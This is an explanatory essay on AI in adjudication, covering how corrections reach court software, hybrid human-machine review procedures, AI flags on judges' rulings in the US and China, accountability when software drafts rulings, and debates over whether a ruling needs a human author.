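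### Getting corrections back into the software

A human judge who is reversed on appeal can read the higher court's reasons and rule differently the next week, but software stays the same until somebody changes it. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns that court systems that rely on AI will remain out of date unless regular software updates are required and funded.

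The right change depends on why the judge reversed the ruling. If the software never received the text message, the court should fix how it takes in documents. If the software misunderstood the law, the court should correct the rule for every later case. If the judge merely preferred a deduction of $1,700 to one of $1,500, and both were reasonable, nothing needs to change.

Automatically retraining the software on the results of appeals would be risky. A judge who upholds a ruling on deferential review has found only that it wasn't clearly wrong. If that ruling is then used as a correct answer in training, the software learns to repeat its own earlier answer. Fresh review causes the same problem when the judge is anchored by the software's ruling. Decisions by judges who haven't seen the software's answer are better training data because they don't depend on it.

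Appeals can also come mostly from one side. Crootof notes that people challenge a government benefits system when it is too strict, which gives the agency a reason to make it more lenient. In Arizona, lawyers reported that defendants made 62% of the requests for a new trial. If builders file most of the appeals in a machine-first court, training on those appeals alone could gradually make the software favor builders. Adding blind decisions from a random sample of cases, including ones that nobody appealed, would reduce this bias.

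A technician can repair a fault in how the software reads files, but a judge should approve any update that changes the law as the court applies it, and the court should publish it. For example, if an update on Tuesday makes text messages count as writing, a builder whose case came up on Monday loses $2,000 that his neighbor, whose case comes up later, gets.

### Law that stops changing

Crootof's larger worry is what she calls *technological-legal lock-in*. Judge-made law often changes through a series of small cases that attract little attention, as judges learn from experience and new judges replace old ones. A rule in software may last longer because changing it takes money and effort, and because the people who work with it may come to see its limits as natural.

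Human review may not solve this. Courts tend to reserve overrides for unusual cases, but when society's views change, an outdated rule produces unfair results in ordinary cases. A judge who encounters the same result every day may stop seeing it as an exception that needs correcting.

Her argument is about how hard it is to change rules once they are in code. A related worry is that judges will set fewer precedents if machines take the routine cases. One reply is that most routine cases don't set precedents, and courts can choose appeals for their legal importance. For example, a court may need only one well-argued case to settle whether a text message counts as writing. It could waive the fee, pay for a lawyer on each side, and have a senior judge write a full ruling.

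This would work for questions that people already recognize as important. But if the law changes through small cases whose importance becomes clear only later, nobody will know which ones to choose. A court could also send a random 5% of routine cases straight to human judges, and some of their rulings might raise questions that nobody had thought to ask. Crootof also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh to replace AI judges every three years to keep up with changing attitudes.

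Lock-in can have benefits. As Crootof acknowledges, societies sometimes make rules hard to change on purpose, as they do with constitutions. But a software company that decides how its product treats text messages has no mandate to do that.

If an appeal judge asks only whether the software's interpretation of the law was reasonable, she could uphold both a program that counts text messages as writing and one that doesn't, leaving the law unsettled. This is a strong reason to review legal questions afresh, even if an audit justifies deferring to the software on the facts. Anderson and Menell recommended a similar split for human judges in patent cases, and the US Supreme Court adopted one in *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015).

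## AI second opinions on human rulings

An appeal reaches a judge only if somebody objects, but a court could also have software check its judges' rulings, including those that nobody challenges. Suppose a judge reads the builder's file, misses the text message and decides that the homeowner owes $8,500. The software reads the same file independently and arrives at $10,500, so someone looks at the case again. This kind of check works best against scattered errors.

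### When the check takes place

If the software checks a draft ruling before the court issues it, the judge can correct the figure before either party relies on it. But the parties don't see the exchange, so they can't tell whether she changed her mind because she had missed a message or because she learned that other judges usually award less.

If AI software checks a ruling after the judge issues it, her original decision stays on record, but the court needs a way to reopen the case. If the software flags the ruling on day 40 and the deadline for an appeal was day 30, the flag may come too late to help the party who would have appealed.

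A judge can also consult a chatbot on her own initiative. She chooses when to ask and how to word the question, and she can ignore an answer she dislikes. The answer is a second opinion only if she has already formed her own view.

In each case the judge should decide before she sees the machine's answer, so that it doesn't anchor her. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes this anchoring effect among Chinese prosecutors. Those who saw an AI's recommended sentence first found it very hard to depart from, even when the facts might have justified a different one.

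If a judge rules before seeing the AI's opinion, it can't influence her first answer, but it may still influence her final one. A judge who has written "$10,500" and then learns that most judges would award $8,500 may find it easier to change her figure than to defend it. How much an alert pushes her toward conformity probably depends on what it contains. She can check an alert like "Page 14 has a text message that the ruling doesn't mention", but "this ruling differs from 92% of similar cases" gives her a reason to worry without identifying a possible mistake. A court could keep her first answer on file, count how often alerts change rulings, and ask another judge whether the changes in a sample of cases were improvements.

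### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a procedure in which the first judge never has to choose between her own answer and the machine's:

1. A person decides the case.
2. A machine decides it separately.
3. If they agree, the decision stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person decides, and that decision is final.

At least one person has therefore chosen every final outcome. Let *p* be each person's chance of being right and *m* the machine's. If there are only two possible answers and everyone's mistakes are independent, the chance that the final decision is right is

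*pm + p²(1 − m) + pm(1 − p)*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The second term covers cases where the machine is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the machine.

Suppose a court has 1,000 cases, and its judges and its software are each right 80% of the time. The first judge and the software agree in 680 cases and are both wrong in 40 of them. A second judge decides the 320 cases where they disagree and gets 64 wrong. The court issues 104 wrong rulings, compared with 200 if one judge decided each case alone. If two judges decided every case and a third voted only when they disagreed, the court would also issue 104 wrong rulings, but its judges would have to make 2,320 individual decisions instead of 1,320.

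The formula implies that the tree improves on a single judge by *p(1 − p)(2m − 1)*, so in theory any machine that does better than a coin flip helps. Software that was right only 60% of the time would still cut the wrong rulings from 200 to 168, but a second judge would have to decide 440 cases.

The tree beats the majority vote only if the machine is more accurate than the average judge. To beat the machine as well, the tree needs judges nearly as accurate as the machine. With judges at 80% and a machine at 90%, the tree's accuracy is 92.8%, which is higher than that of either the majority vote or the machine alone. With a machine at 95%, the tree reaches 94.4%, so the court would make fewer mistakes by using the machine alone. These figures also assume that the judges and the machine make mistakes independently. Berger and colleagues show that the tree has less room to beat both alternatives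 as human and machine mistakes become more alike.

The tree was tested on six existing datasets: two on diagnosing skin cancer from images, two on forecasting world events, one on spotting deepfake videos, and one on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. In all six, it was more accurate than a three-person majority vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It also beat majority votes among 15 people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, so the case for the tree depends on wanting a person to approve every decision.

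The evidence for using this procedure in court is weaker than these results suggest. None of the datasets contained court rulings. The smallest gain came from the rearrest data, the only set related to the legal system, and even there people were making predictions that could be checked against later events. The researchers also didn't test the procedure on live cases. They combined answers that people had already given, so the "second person" never knew that there had been a disagreement. A second judge would know, unless the court also sent her some cases in which the first judge and the machine agreed. Reviewing those cases would also catch some of their shared mistakes.

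The builder's case also has more than two possible outcomes. A court could split it into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text message counts as writing and whether the builder caused the leak. It could then send the second judge only the question in dispute. Berger and colleagues expect the tree to work for open-ended problems but did not test this.

A court can also adjust which mistakes the tree makes. In eviction cases, it might set the software to answer "don't evict" unless the landlord's case is very strong. Two judges would then have to agree to most evictions, while one judge could usually let a tenant stay.

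### Finding unusual rulings

*Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) proposes software that predicts how a court's judges would usually decide a case and sends the most unusual rulings to people for review.

They would train a model on the court's past rulings but leave out details that shouldn't affect the result, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day, or whether the judge's football team had won the night before. The prediction is roughly the share of judges who would rule for the claimant, averaged over good and bad days. A ruling's *degree of error* is the difference between this prediction and the actual ruling. If the model gives an asylum claim a 95% chance of success, the degree of error is 0.05 if the judge grants the claim and 0.95 if she refuses it, which would put the refusal near the top of the list for review.

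In their example, claimants win 90% of type X cases, 10% of type Y cases and 50% of type Z cases. A court that wants to correct mistakes should first review the X cases that claimants lost and the Y cases that they won. In Z cases the judges are evenly divided, so reviewing those cases is more useful for developing the law.

Laqueur and Copus suggest that a court might prioritize rulings that score above 0.5 if the reviewer decides afresh, and only those above 0.8 if she must defer to the original judge. The court could also charge lower appeal fees for rulings with higher scores. They note that if a screen sent reviewers only wrong rulings, the reviewers could reduce errors even by deciding with coin flips.

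All of this depends on their definition of an error as a ruling that most of the court's judges would think wrong. Those can be very different rulings from the ones that the evidence and the law don't support.

The proposal includes no dataset or test. Laqueur and Copus later analyzed parole decisions in New York, and Laqueur estimated that the parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, according to UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023). But that study, Laqueur and Copus (2024), evaluated decisions by the risk to public safety rather than by how far they departed from the board's usual practice, so it can't show whether unusual rulings tend to be bad. A court could test this by having judges decide 200 high-scoring and 200 low-scoring cases again without seeing the first ruling or the score.

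Laqueur and Copus argue that their proposal avoids the main objections to algorithms in law:

- **Bad data:** Unlike arrest records, a court's record of its own rulings is accurate and covers every case it decided.
- **Due process:** The software doesn't decide anyone's case. It only helps choose which rulings get a second look, which courts already do with fees and quick checks by staff.
- **Secrecy:** The court can publish the model, because a party who games it wins only a review, which a weak case will probably lose.
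- **Narrow use:** Every court has past rulings, while few have an outcome like rearrest that they can predict.
- **Lock-in:** People still make all the rulings, so the model can change as their views change.

The due process argument is fairly convincing, since a preliminary check by an overworked member of staff isn't an individual hearing either. The argument about data is weaker, because rulings can be recorded accurately and still be biased. If nearly all the judges are too harsh on one group, that harshness will look normal. The argument about gaming is also incomplete, because parties who benefit from delay gain from a review even if they lose it.

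### A judge who breaks with an unjust norm

Suppose the law says that text messages count as writing, but 95% of a court's judges ignore them. One judge follows the law and awards the builder the extra $2,000. Her ruling has a degree of error of 0.95, while rulings that ignore a text message score 0.05. The court will therefore review her correct ruling and not the incorrect ones.

Laqueur and Copus accept much of this. They think the law rarely has an objectively correct answer and that appeals exist to enforce the consensus among judges, although they agree that minority views matter for the progress of justice. They could add that the flag only prompts a person to review the ruling. If the appeal judge agrees that text messages count, the flag will have brought an important question to her sooner, and every later builder could benefit.

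That works only if the appeal judge doesn't share the norm. If she does, the flag helps her find and reverse the correct ruling. The software also doesn't help the builders who lost under the norm. Even if the share of judges who count text messages rises to 30%, a ruling that ignores them scores only 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the software won't flag such rulings until most judges have abandoned the norm.

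For the model to change with the judges, as promised, some judges must also keep making unusual rulings. They may stop if being flagged hurts their careers. The court's records would then look more unanimous, and the next version of the model would rate any departure as even more unusual.

As a partial remedy, the court could let judges mark a departure from the prediction as deliberate and explain it in a sentence, such as "the contract law counts electronic messages." It could send these rulings to an appeal judge as legal questions, without the score, and treat unexplained departures as possible mistakes. It should also review a random sample of rulings that match the prediction, because the cases of builders who lost as predicted are never flagged.

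### Deviation warnings in China

Chinese courts have built a version of this check that puts much more pressure on judges. The Diplomat (2019) described early work on an "abnormal judgment warning" for judgments that differ greatly from those in similar cases. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) reports that judges must now search for similar cases before they rule, and that software warns them when a draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep her draft must first justify it to the court's leadership.

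Courts also have some control over what the software treats as unusual. Luo found that internal court authorities often define what counts as a similar case. The Jamestown Foundation describes a system in which each court chooses the kinds of cases to flag. The system sends warnings to a higher court, where a person assesses the case and can guide the lower court. A losing party who later appeals to that higher court may be asking it to reject its own guidance.

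Ferrari and colleagues report that FaXin, a national AI model that China's top court introduced in 2024, alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. The system records what the judge does and links this to her performance review. The parties see the judgment but not the data or the algorithm that influenced it.

The warning appears only after the judge has written her draft, but it can still influence what she writes. If she knows that a warning will mean extra work and a mark on her record, she has good reason to look up the expected answer before drafting. Luo reports that judges start from recommended outcomes and then look for precedents to justify them. Ferrari and colleagues add that these decisions become training data for later versions of the system, so agreement between judges and software becomes weaker evidence that either is right.

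The systems may still do some good. The European Chinese Law Research Hub reports that a system its researchers studied in criminal cases appeared to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentencing more consistent, which matters to defendants whose treatment would otherwise depend on chance. Luo draws on fieldwork and documents, but doesn't count how many drafts judges change after a warning or how many get worse.

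Liu Guixiang, a senior judge on China's Supreme People's Court, said that final decisions must rest with humans (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). The court's president, Zhang Jun, cautioned in March 2026 against unchecked use of AI in the courtroom (Caixin, 2026, *Two Sessions*). Neither statement settles the problem with AI warnings about rulings, because a judge who gives in to such a warning still makes the final decision.

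### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, a tribunal inside a government agency, hears veterans' appeals of decisions on their benefits. Lawyers rather than software check its drafts, so its experience offers a human comparison but doesn't test AI.

For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a full-time team of lawyers. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so she could correct it before the decision went out. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the random selection to measure the effect of the reviews in nearly 600,000 cases, and found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won a reversal.

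Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the program's design probably made it ineffective. Its lawyers were supposed to prevent reversals and also measure the Board's accuracy, but each error they recorded lowered the accuracy figure. David Ames, a co-author who used to run the reviews, called that figure "essentially arbitrary" in Medical Xpress (2019). *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article on three federal agencies, also found deep ambiguity about the purpose of such reviews.

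In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the GAO (the audit office of the US Congress), Curda (2023) describes how the reviews worked more recently. The lawyers looked only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable", and most of the team had to agree on an error. The judge then got a memo, which she could ignore. Judges asked the team to reconsider only about once a month, and the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors. It has since told the GAO that it records whether judges accept the feedback.

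In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts in the Board's newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Yet the court above the Board sent back, at least in part, about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed to it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the appealed decisions aren't a random sample. But about three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending decisions back concerned inadequate explanations, and reviewers who flag only undebatable errors will probably let many weak explanations pass.

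Software could read every draft instead of a small sample, but that wouldn't help much if it looked for the same narrow set of errors and judges could ignore it without giving a reason. The Board's judges had too little reason to act on a memo. Chinese judges may have the opposite problem when they receive a warning. A middle course would be to require judges to answer each flag briefly in writing, but keep those answers out of performance reviews.

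### Judges who ask a chatbot what a word means

Some American judges have asked language models about the ordinary meaning of words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper made an insurance claim after a child was hurt on a ground-level trampoline that the landscaper had installed. One question for the federal appeals court was whether installing it was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, and both said that it could be. He described the exchange in a separate opinion, but the court decided the case on another ground.

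A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The answers varied in wording but had much in common. He suggested that models could be useful for such phrases because dictionaries usually define only the separate words, while models learn from a vast amount of ordinary writing.

This modest use of AI has some merit, but ten similar answers can all be wrong. The wording of the question may also matter. "Is a text message a form of writing?" and "Would most people say that a change agreed by text was made in writing?" could get different answers. Even a correct answer about ordinary usage won't settle the builder's case if the law gives "writing" a special meaning.

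Judge Newsom published his questions and the AI answers, so lawyers could repeat the exercise or criticize it. A judge who asks an AI privately can try several wordings of a question and remember only the answer she likes. It would be fairer to show the parties the exchange before she rules, so that either side can argue that she asked the wrong question.

### False alarms and who sees the flag

Suppose a judge gets 100 of 1,000 rulings wrong, and software flags 70 of those as errors, along with 90 correct rulings. More than half of the 160 flags are false alarms. If she checks each flagged ruling carefully, she might correct 50 wrong rulings and change five right ones to wrong ones, which leaves 45 fewer errors. If she accepts most flags without checking them carefully, she might correct 65 but change 60 right ones to wrong ones, for a net reduction of only five.

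The better the judge, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. If a judge makes only 20 mistakes and the software flags the same proportions of her right and wrong rulings, 14 flags will be right and 98 will be wrong. After a month of this, she may dismiss every flag without looking at it. The court can raise the threshold for a flag, but the software will then miss more mistakes. Some false alarms will remain at any threshold, because the judge may have had a good reason that isn't in the data, such as a witness who changed his story at the hearing.

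How much harm a false alarm does also depends on who sees it.

| Who sees the flag | What this helps with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | She can fix a slip before it hurts anyone | She ignores the flag, or gives in and nobody knows |
| Her supervisor | Someone notices if she ignores good flags | She rules so as to avoid flags |
| The appeal court | It can look for mistakes that nobody appealed | The reviewer assumes that the ruling is wrong |
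| The parties | The loser learns that there may be a mistake | The winner has to fight an appeal over a false alarm |

A court can avoid some of these problems by giving different people different information. The judge could see each flag and what prompted it, while her supervisor sees only totals for the whole court. An appeal judge could get the file without the score.

Once the ruling is out, the parties have the best claim to see a flag, because they live with any mistake. More of the people wrongly accused of fraud in Michigan might have appealed if a letter had told them that a second check had reached a different result. A party should be able to use a flag to get a review more easily, for example with a lower fee or a longer deadline.

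The builder shouldn't be able to use the flag as proof that the ruling was wrong. In the first example above, most flagged rulings were right, and a score based on past cases doesn't explain what the judge got wrong. But if the flag points to a text message on page 14, she should be able to use that message, regardless of whether a person or an AI found it.

The absence of a flag shouldn't count against anyone either. In the same example, 30 of the 100 wrong rulings had no flag. A builder who learns that the software found nothing unusual may give up a good appeal, so a court that tells parties about its checks should also tell them how many mistakes the checks miss.

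## Who answers for the decision

A builder who loses $2,000 because nobody took his text message into account will want reasons, consequences for whoever made the mistake, and a correction. He can approach the person named on the ruling, but that person may not be able to provide all three.

A judge who works alone writes the reasons for her own rulings. If the appeal court reverses her for overlooking a builder's text message, she takes such messages into account next time. When software drafts the ruling, this work is split up. The software writes the reasons that appear under the judge's name, and the reversal goes on her record, but only the software company (the vendor) or the court's administrators can stop later drafts from leaving out such messages.

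| Arrangement | Judge | Court administration | Vendor | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only | Gives reasons, faces reversal or discipline, corrects herself | Can reassign cases | No role | Can change the law |
| Triage | Answers for the ruling but not for the track | Can explain the track and move the case | Can fix the sorting | Can require courts to tell people how they were sorted |
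| Second opinion | Gives reasons and decides what to do about a flag | Chooses who sees flags and how many there are | Can fix bad flags | Can let parties reopen a flagged case |
| Draft-and-sign | Adopts the software's reasons, takes the blame, can fix one ruling at a time | Chose the software, sets the workload, can switch it off | Can fix every later draft | Can require disclosure |
| Machine-first decision | Gives reasons and corrects errors only if someone objects | Has to answer for unchallenged rulings and can reopen them | Can fix every later ruling | Authorizes the scheme and sets the right to appeal |
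| Machine-only | No role | Has to answer for every ruling | Can fix every later ruling | Can change the law but will rarely rescue one loser |

*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026), an article on construction disputes, describes a small machine-first decision of this kind already in use in England. In Online Civil Money Claims, a court service for small claims, an algorithm sets the instalments when someone admits a debt but asks for time to pay. Either party can then ask a judge to reconsider. If the formula overestimates what people can afford, the judge can lower one debtor's instalments, but debtors who didn't ask keep paying too much until somebody changes the formula.

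Although the vendor can repair the most, it often has the least to lose. It may lose a contract, but it is less clear whether it would have to pay for the harm. In July 2026 a judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by a lawyer whom court officials had referred for discipline over AI errors in her brief. The judge declined to rule on product liability claims against OpenAI, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026). Those claims concerned a lawyer's use of AI, so even a ruling on them would have been only a rough guide to what a court's vendor owes the builder.

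In *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Briggs (2026) says that judges take an oath and lawyers have professional rules, but the AI platforms belong to a few large, mostly American companies that the UK does not regulate and that owe it no loyalty. He thinks that court procedure rules may not be the main way to control them.

### The signer who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people who work with automated systems can act like the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame even if she had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve had received the signal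 to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed, when in fact it was stuck open.

A judge who reads a summary that omits a text message is in a similar position. Suppose the court gives her 40 drafts a day and checking one against its file takes an hour, so she can check about eight. If one of the other 32 is wrong, the public will think she was careless, although the administrator who set the workload had more control over the result than she did.

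*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains how institutions get into this position. It distinguishes several jobs a human can have in an automated system, including correcting errors, keeping the system running in an emergency, treating people with dignity, slowing the process down and taking responsibility. Lawmakers often require a human without saying which job they have in mind, and the jobs need different conditions. A judge who is supposed to correct errors needs the file and enough time, while one who is there to take responsibility only needs to be present. If a court promises the public that its judges will correct errors but gives them 40 drafts a day, their job in practice is to take the blame.

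In the American cases so far, some of the blame went to people below the judge. Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge who blamed an intern for his faulty ruling, banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes his letter, which says the intern had also violated his law school's policy. Both claims may be true, but the intern had no power to issue a ruling.

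Judges can face consequences too. Henry Wingate, the Mississippi judge whose clerk had used AI, replaced his faulty order without explaining why. The replacement cited a case that didn't exist, and he incorporated it into a later injunction, according to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a commentary that quotes the appeal ruling at length. In October 2026 the federal appeals court removed him from the case. Overley (2026), in *'Grave Errors'*, reports that the court described his orders as full of "falsehoods and fabrications". The court also faulted his legal analysis, so it's hard to say whether the AI errors alone would have led to his removal.

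A California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking citations the parties had submitted. Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge, told a conference at Stanford that the case, *Campos v. Munoz*, put judges on notice that they can face discipline for signing AI-generated work unchecked (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

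These judges don't fit the crumple zone very well. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes, so they had enough control to deserve most of the blame. A missing text message is a better example, because the judge might have had to read the whole file to find it. A fair rule would depend on what the judge could have caught in the time the court gave her.

Brazil's rules partly follow this logic, as Briggs describes them. A judge who uses a private AI subscription is personally and entirely responsible for the decision and the information in it. The rules create no equivalent liability for tools that the court approved and supplied. It is reasonable for a judge who picks her own tool to bear more of the risk, but somebody in the administration then has to answer for the approved ones. Brazil also requires the court's internal system to record AI use automatically, even if the judge doesn't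 mention it in her ruling. If a tool turns out to be faulty, the court can at least find the cases in which judges used it.

### Phillips v. Parlade

On August 12, 2026, a federal court in Nevada held in *Phillips v. Parlade* that a judge accused of leaving a ruling to AI kept her immunity from suit. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* (Berman, 2026) quotes the central passages of the opinion.

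T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his family court case. He made two arguments:

1. Parlade had relied "wholly" on AI to issue a ruling, "without any discretionary human thought", so the ruling was not a judicial act.
2. Because she had delegated all of her decision-making, she had acted in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction".

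Each argument was aimed at an exception to judicial immunity, which otherwise protects judges even when they act wrongly, maliciously or beyond their authority.

To decide whether the judge's conduct was judicial, the court considered whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in her chambers, whether the dispute centered on a case before her, and whether it arose from dealing with her in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and this ruling came in Phillips's own case. He hadn't alleged that anything happened outside her chambers. The court therefore held that the conduct was judicial. It also held that he had cited no authority showing a clear absence of jurisdiction. It dismissed the case with prejudice, so he can't file the same claim again.

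The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may delegate a ruling to it. Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips relied on a ruling in which Parlade denied five of his motions together because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said the motions had the heading, but not in capital letters, and that only a machine would have missed it. That is weak evidence, since a tired clerk or a simple text search could have made the same mistake.

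Phillips's first argument is more interesting than his evidence. Meliniotis quotes an English case from 1827, which held that immunity exists so that judges can be "free in thought and independent in judgment". If a judge did no thinking, it's fair to ask what the immunity protects. But if immunity depended on how a judge reached her ruling, any losing party could get around it by alleging that the judge had used AI, and she would have to hand over her notes and search history to disprove it. Phillips had already filed at least nine other federal cases over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts and won none of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025).

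The ruling leaves accountability for AI decisions about the same as for human ones, because a judge who decided by tossing a coin would presumably be immune too. Immunity also makes it hard to get damages from court staff. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* in another case states that immunity extends to staff whose acts are an integral part of judging. A party can still appeal or, as Tom's Hardware points out, file a disciplinary complaint. But a lawsuit can force people to produce evidence, and this one ended before anyone had to show how Parlade reached her decision. An appeal court would usually look only at whether her decision was right.

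### One system or a thousand judges

Some people think software could be easier to hold to account than judges. Kleinberg, Sunstein and colleagues argued this about discrimination in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A person who discriminates may hide the reason or not know it, but investigators can examine an algorithm's data and the goal it was given, and test how it treats different groups, if the law makes its owners keep the records.

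For courts, part of the argument is that one program is easier to audit and correct than many judges. If about one ruling in ten is wrong, experts would have to redo about 400 rulings to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. That is manageable for one program, but 1,000 judges with their own habits would require 400 for each, or 400,000 in total. If the audit finds that the program ignores text messages, one change fixes the problem, while 1,000 judges would need training, and some of them would disagree.

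Meliniotis argues against relying on a single system. Human bias is spread across many judges, each of whom has to disclose conflicts of interest and can be challenged, criticized or corrected. A single program repeats its bias in every case, and nobody is responsible for its rulings as their author. He also says that nobody can meaningfully inspect or contest the program's bias, but this is too strong, because a court can test for some biases by swapping the parties' names.

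A court's mistakes are also harder to notice when everyone gets the same answer. If one judge counts text messages and another doesn't, the builder's lawyer has a reason to think the second judge is wrong. But he may assume the law doesn't count them if the only program in use never does.

The larger problem is that a system can be auditable without anyone auditing it. Michigan's fraud software ran for almost two years, even though it was a single system with a few large faults. Audits also depend on access. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) calls for a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models. Without something like that, a court has to rely largely on what the vendor tells it.

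A court also has difficulty imposing consequences on a system it depends on. It can remove one judge and carry on, but switching off a program that issues half its rulings would create a huge backlog, so administrators will be tempted to keep using the program after a bad audit. Repeated errors are probably easier to find and fix in a single system than among judges, but only if a named official has to publish the audits and can suspend the software without creating such a backlog.

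### Whether a ruling needs a human author

Even perfect audits wouldn't satisfy Meliniotis. He argues that when the state forces someone to obey a ruling, for example by taking the homeowner's money, there has to be a person whose judgment it is. He draws on four philosophers:

- **Aristotle:** Judging takes practical wisdom, which includes seeing which facts matter in a messy situation and committing to an answer despite doubt.
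- **Ronald Dworkin:** A ruling is a moral judgment, so its author has to be able to say sincerely that it is her best view of what the law requires.
- **Lon Fuller:** Law needs officials who understand that its rules bind them and who can change when people criticize them.
- **Jürgen Habermas:** Force is legitimate only if the decision-maker has listened to the parties' reasons and answered them.

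He derives two minimum conditions from these. A responsible human must own the result as her judgment, and a court must be able to supervise the process. He doesn't require judges to be wise or kind. He doesn't require written reasons either, since parties to an English arbitration can agree to do without them. He thinks AI may well become more accurate than most human tribunals but still couldn't meet the first condition.

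He considers mixed arrangements the bigger threat. A judge who starts from software's summary of a dispute becomes an editor of the decision and eventually just issues it. Courts that accept this also give up their best argument against full automation. If software may frame the issues, weigh the evidence and write the reasons, and it makes fewer mistakes than people, it is hard to explain what a judge's signature adds.

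Meliniotis would therefore limit AI to clerical tasks and, at most, to helping judges express conclusions they have already reached. Under this limit, AI could draft a ruling after the judge decides, but it might not be allowed to prepare a timeline of the evidence. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would not be allowed, even though the parties can correct its summary. He expects that the parties will disagree about the summary and that pressure to save time will weaken this safeguard.

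His argument also applies to law clerks, who summarize files and draft rulings. If that work is part of judging, many American judges delegated some of it long before AI. He points out that an adjudicator can't quietly ask an old friend for a view on a live case. But judges ask their clerks every day without telling the parties. He could reply that clerks are easier to supervise than software, but that doesn't show that a judge must do all of this work herself.

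Briggs raises a similar worry on practical grounds. He expects AI to help people without lawyers file a "tsunami" of small and medium claims, and he doubts that taxpayers will fund enough judges to decide them. AI that only helps with minor tasks won't save enough time. But he asks whether the public would still be getting the human judge it expects if an AI decided the case and drafted the judgment, and the judge only approved the AI's plan and reviewed its draft. He also asks how judges would keep their skills if they only reviewed the AI's work.

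He calls the choice between judges and robots a "democratic question" for the public to decide. He guesses that people would accept a robot for a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if they could lose their liberty, home or children, or go bankrupt. He suggests that human judges contribute equity, mercy and, for now, better reasoning, and he urges judges and academics to work out a fuller account.

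Mercy is difficult to assess. In Posner and Saran's first experiment, the federal judges responded to a sympathetic defendant and GPT-4o did not. The judges may have been showing mercy, or they may have been ignoring the law for someone they liked. Mercy also matters more in an eviction than in a dispute over a roof.

One reply to both Meliniotis and Briggs is that the parties mostly want the right result. If software gets five rulings in 100 wrong and judges get ten wrong, insisting on a judge means five extra wrong rulings. Meliniotis answers that accuracy isn't the issue. I don't find that enough, because five more people would wrongly lose their cases for the sake of a principle they may not share.

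Greater accuracy is a reason to let an AI decide only where someone can tell which rulings are right. The case for a human judge is strongest when the law leaves a real choice, such as how much to reduce a tenant's rent for a leak, because someone should have to defend that choice.

Others reply that human judges are opaque too, like those in the trademark cases who listed factors they didn't seem to use. Meliniotis accepts that people often rationalize their decisions afterwards, but answers that a judge is still a person who can accept criticism, change and take public responsibility for her decision. That is true, and software can't take responsibility in the same way, but it doesn't make her reasoning easier to check. Nobody gets to cross-examine her about how she decided, and an appeal court reads her written reasons much as it would read a machine's.

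### Why a signature makes a ruling look fair

People tend to see a machine's ruling as less fair than a judge's. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether adding a human reviewer changes this. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

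The human reviewer closed the gap overall, even when the reviewer barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives but only partially among Black liberals, possibly because a judge's approval reassures people less if they trust courts less, though other explanations could fit too. A court that surveyed its users and published only the average would miss this difference.

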